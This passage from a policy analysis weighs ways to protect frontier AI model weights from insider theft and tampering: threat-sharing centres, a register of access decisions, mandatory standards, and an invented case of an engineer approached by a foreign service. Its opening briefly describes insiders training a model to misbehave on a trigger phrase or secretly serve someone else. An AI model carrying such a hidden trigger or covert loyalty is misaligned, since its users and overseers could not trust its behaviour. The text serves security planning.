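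Banerjee and Aarne worry more about tampering than theft. They list insiders among the people who might train a model to misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase, or to secretly serve someone else's interests. An insider could do this without removing any data, so limits on outgoing data would not help. Their proposal therefore gives developers a reason to care about engineers who can change the weights as well as those who can copy them.

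A centre could be very good at recognising a foreign service's campaign to recruit developers' staff. Suppose that engineers at three developers each receive an offer of paid consulting from the same unknown firm. The centre could connect the three offers, while each developer's security team would see only one odd message. It could circulate the firm's name and method of approach without naming the engineers. Members could then warn their staff, and an engineer who had already accepted the offer would have a chance to come forward.

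Naming the engineer who accepted would be much harder. Companies that share cyber threats rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from lawsuits and competition law if they follow its rules. The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator describes, for example, a software weakness, a way of defeating a security control or a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. Before sharing one, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Government guidance gives personnel files, including disciplinary records, as an example of information unlikely to be directly related.

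An insider's name might occasionally qualify. If Dana, the engineer in the earlier invented case, had used her account to get past a security control, a lawyer could argue that her identity was part of describing the attack. But the facts that matter most before any copying starts, such as an undeclared job or a meeting with a foreign official, don't involve an attack on a computer system.

The act also suits technical indicators for practical reasons. If a bank circulates the address of a malicious server, every other member can search its own logs for it within minutes. A wrong address does little harm, and members can unblock it a week later. But a developer that has never employed Dana cannot check the statement "Dana is a risk" against its own records. A false statement could end her career, and changing jobs would not make it outdated.

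Even the technical protections may lapse. The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress's latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, support the extension. But in July the Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to start debate on its own version of the bill because of unrelated disputes. Senator Rand Paul, who also blocked the quick renewal of the chemical plant programme, wants any long-term extension to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies could still share information if the act lapsed, but their lawyers would be more cautious.

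A centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would also need influence in Washington. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

### Developers share a register of access decisions

AI developers could share a register modelled on the nuclear industry's database. A developer that refused or withdrew someone's access to model weights would record the date and a contact, but not the reason. If that person applied for similar work at another participating developer, the new employer would see the entry and ask the first developer to explain it. The new employer would need the applicant's written consent both to see the entry and to ask about it.

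In Dana's case, this would make up for the uninformative reference, because the rival developer would learn that her old employer had withdrawn her access and could compare the employer's explanation with hers. Because the rival would be asking with her permission, the old employer would have more legal protection than if it had volunteered a warning. Each developer would have to decide about her independently, since an agreement to reject everyone on the register could break competition law.

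If an outside company ran the register, the company would probably count as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Dana could then see her entry and dispute it. This kind of disclosure makes secret counterintelligence checks difficult, but it would be an advantage here because a register of ordinary employment decisions has few informants to protect.

The register would contain only what developers had discovered, so it would not include what an intelligence agency knew about a foreign recruiter. Entries could also come too late to inform a hiring decision. Xuechen Li had already accepted his job at OpenAI when he left xAI, so a register would have contained nothing about him while OpenAI was deciding whether to hire him.

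A wrong entry would be especially damaging in AI. An expert in training the largest models has only a handful of possible employers, and all of them would see the entry, whereas a nuclear electrician can find work at a factory. An entry without a reason would also look the same for a spy as for a critic. If the register had existed in September 2026, OpenAI might have entered the three safety researchers it dismissed over disputed contacts with outsiders. Every other developer would have seen that OpenAI had withdrawn the researchers' access before hearing the researchers' side. This design should probably wait until an independent body can hear appeals and delete entries quickly.

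### The government sets mandatory security standards

All four designs described so far depend on companies that want to take part. Mitch and colleagues compared purely voluntary collaboration with three ways to make security standards binding on developers. Their ratings of these models are judgements based on seven existing regimes and expert interviews, because nobody has tried any of the models on AI.

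| RAND's model | Who would run it | How it would enforce the standards | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections, penalties and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration | Outside assessors and loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
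| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Outside audits and loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | No single body | None | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues put access to government vetting programmes in the last row. That row would also be the place for an access recommendation a developer can ignore, a classified briefing it can decline and a sharing centre it can leave.

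The first model would need a new law from Congress. It would cover every developer whose AI models passed a risk threshold, including those that sold nothing to the government. Inspectors would visit, government specialists would try to break into the company's systems, and developers would file risk reports every quarter. Staff who reported violations would have legal protection. The second model would use the government's buying power, so a developer could escape it by giving up federal customers. Under the third, developers would write much of the standard. They would understand it better than an official, but would also have a reason to keep it easy to meet.

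A security standard can require controls such as two-person approval, which, unlike shared findings, protect the weights even when nobody suspects the thief. But a standard alone does not identify a particular engineer as a risk. Legislators could therefore also require a developer to submit weight custodians for vetting, act on a recommendation within a day and answer another developer's questions about a former custodian. The same law would have to include the employee's rights, because otherwise an inspector would enforce the company's duties but nobody would enforce those rights.

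Such a regime would need a capable agency to run it, and the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's AI centre, has few resources. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press. A regulator with so few people might collect security plans without checking them.

The politics are also unfavourable, though not hopeless. The June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Trump rejected calls for AI regulation at the United Nations in September, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. But *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged the administration to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing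 mandatory.

### How the five designs compare

| Design | What authority allows it? | What does the developer learn? | Must anyone act? | How is the employee heard? | How is it most likely to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and an access recommendation | The June memorandum and consent; some checks need a statute | Grant, limit or refuse, without the evidence | No, unless Congress requires it | No procedure yet | The evidence is wrong and nobody at the company can tell |
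| Cleared security officers | Existing clearance programmes | Possibly the name and the evidence | No | Not at all while the warning is secret | The agency stays silent |
| Information-sharing centre | Voluntary membership; the 2015 act protects technical sharing | Methods and suspicious firms, rarely names | No | Seldom necessary, because nobody names them | The warning never reaches the engineer it concerns |
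| Register of access decisions | Consent, within employment and competition law | That another developer withdrew access, and why if it asks | No, each developer decides | They can see and dispute the entry | One mistake or grudge blocks a career |
| Mandatory standards | A new law, or conditions on federal contracts | What controls it must have; findings only if the law adds them | Yes | Only if the law gives them a right | A weak regulator checks paperwork |

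Mandatory standards would probably protect the most weights, largely by making it hard for any one employee to take them. The access recommendation is better than the alternatives for passing a finding from the government to an employer. It can cover foreign nationals, it reveals little about sources, and a manager without a clearance can act on it. To be reliable, it would also need a cleared officer at the developer who can question a doubtful recommendation, and a law that gives the engineer an independent appeal.

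### An approach to an engineer who can copy weights

Suppose Owen, an American engineer, maintains the servers that hold a developer's best model. At a conference in Lisbon he meets a consultant who pays experts for advice about computing. Owen takes two paid calls and doesn't tell his employer. The consultant works for a foreign intelligence service. A month later the NSA intercepts a message in which the consultant tells his superiors that Owen has agreed to help them get the model.

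Under today's rules, the NSA has no duty to warn the developer, because nobody has threatened violence. Its legal duty to alert the FBI about leaks to foreign powers does not apply either, because the model is not classified. The NSA would very probably tell the FBI anyway. FBI agents open an inquiry and find the payments, which could be for espionage or for ordinary consulting. They want to watch Owen before he learns that they are investigating him.

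The developer sees nothing unusual. Owen opens the servers every day because that is his job. A colleague saw him having dinner with the consultant and assumed he was looking for a new job. Staff have heard warnings about this sort of approach, as Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes, but Owen has told nobody about the consultant because he would have to admit to undeclared paid work.

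If the FBI then says nothing, Owen may keep his access to the weights for months. If it gives the developer his name without explaining the evidence, the developer may dismiss him that afternoon, which would alert both him and the consultant that something was wrong.

Now suppose the stronger version of the access recommendation is in force. Owen agreed to continuing government vetting when he joined the team, and he is one of 40 custodians on the developer's list. An analyst at the vetting agency connects the intercepted message with that list. The FBI agrees on a response, and the agency recommends that the developer limit his access for 30 days.

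The recommendation goes to the company's cleared security officer, who may ask how certain the agency is that it has identified the right Owen. The developer already rotates a few custodians to other projects each month, so it moves Owen early instead of escorting him from the building. The officer sends the FBI logs it did not have, which show that Owen has copied nothing unusual and has never tried to avoid two-person approval.

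The agents interview Owen in the third week. He gives them his messages and his notes from the calls. These show that the consultant asked about the storage servers at the end of the second call, and that Owen ended the conversation and did not reply to the next three messages. The consultant had lied to his superiors, perhaps to justify the fees. The agency withdraws its recommendation, Owen returns to the team, and the company deletes the record of the restriction. His manager still speaks to him about undeclared work.

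If Owen's notes had been less complete, the agency might have kept the restriction. Under the appeal procedure, a reviewer from outside the agency would then read the intercepted message, and Owen would get an unclassified summary and could respond to it. He might guess wrongly about what the summary left out. Some governments reduce this problem by appointing a security-cleared lawyer who can see the secret evidence and argue for the person, although the lawyer usually cannot discuss the evidence with the person.

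If Owen had been guilty, the same steps would have ended his access to the weights within a day or so of the match, instead of letting an agency decide when to act. But until the interception, protecting the weights would have depended entirely on the developer's own controls. The design would have achieved nothing if the consultant had been more discreet, or if Owen had worked for a company that declined to join.

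### Companies that do not join

Developers with good security can most easily join a voluntary scheme. A company with weak controls may not want officials inspecting its security, and a foreign intelligence service that learns who has joined can look for recruits at the companies that haven't. If five developers take part and a sixth does not, the sixth becomes the easiest one to steal a model of similar quality from.

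Competition can keep a company out of a voluntary arrangement even if its managers take the threat seriously. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to Reuters. He was giving his view of the whole industry, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Still, a developer that stops its engineers from working with model weights while an agency vets them loses time to a rival that doesn't. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on both.

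A voluntary scheme could still be a useful trial. Two or three developers could submit their weight custodians for a year and publish how many recommendations they received, how long each one took and how many the agency later withdrew. Congress would then have some evidence about error rates before it made the scheme compulsory.

### Leverage over companies and critics

The government that would advise on a developer's staff is also the developer's customer and sometimes its opponent. Section 3(b) of the June memorandum orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military relies on. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by two Council on Foreign Relations fellows,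 highlights the order to end contracts.

Suppose a developer insists on limits to how the military uses its model. An official who resented this could recommend that three of the developer's best engineers lose access, and the developer could not tell whether the reason was an intercepted message or the contract dispute. Agencies can grant waivers from the order to end contracts, including for sharing threat intelligence. But a waiver lasts at most a year, so a developer that needed one to receive warnings might hesitate to annoy the agency that renewed it.

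Critics inside the companies have even more to fear, because a government analyst who knows little about them could mistake them for insider threats. If the government gave no reasons for its recommendation, an employer could also use it to get rid of a critic and blame the government. A vetting agency would need independent oversight at least as much as OpenAI does. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October about its dismissed researchers and asked it to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight existed.

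The independence of the Commerce Department's AI centre has come into question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the centre's work, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. A vetting office could see either effect. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the June executive order added no broader protections for privacy or civil liberties.

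Congress could reduce the danger by placing the vetting in an office that neither buys AI nor negotiates with developers, and by listing the only grounds on which the office may recommend against someone. It could also forbid the office to count lawful criticism, contact with regulators or nationality alone as a ground. The rule on nationality matters because some campaigners want closer scrutiny of foreign staff as a group. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called inadequate oversight of the industry and its foreign employees a national security threat, according to Mint. Under such pressure, an office might recommend against every Chinese engineer to avoid having to defend its judgements about individuals.

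Courts would be a weak safeguard, since they rarely review the reasons for refusing a clearance and might treat access recommendations the same way. The appeal body would therefore need the power to see the evidence and overturn the recommendation, and its members would need terms that outlast those of the officials whose decisions they review. It should also publish how many people appealed and how many won. Developers can reduce their dependence on judgements about loyalty by giving fewer people access. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) recommended this after Alfozan's arrest.
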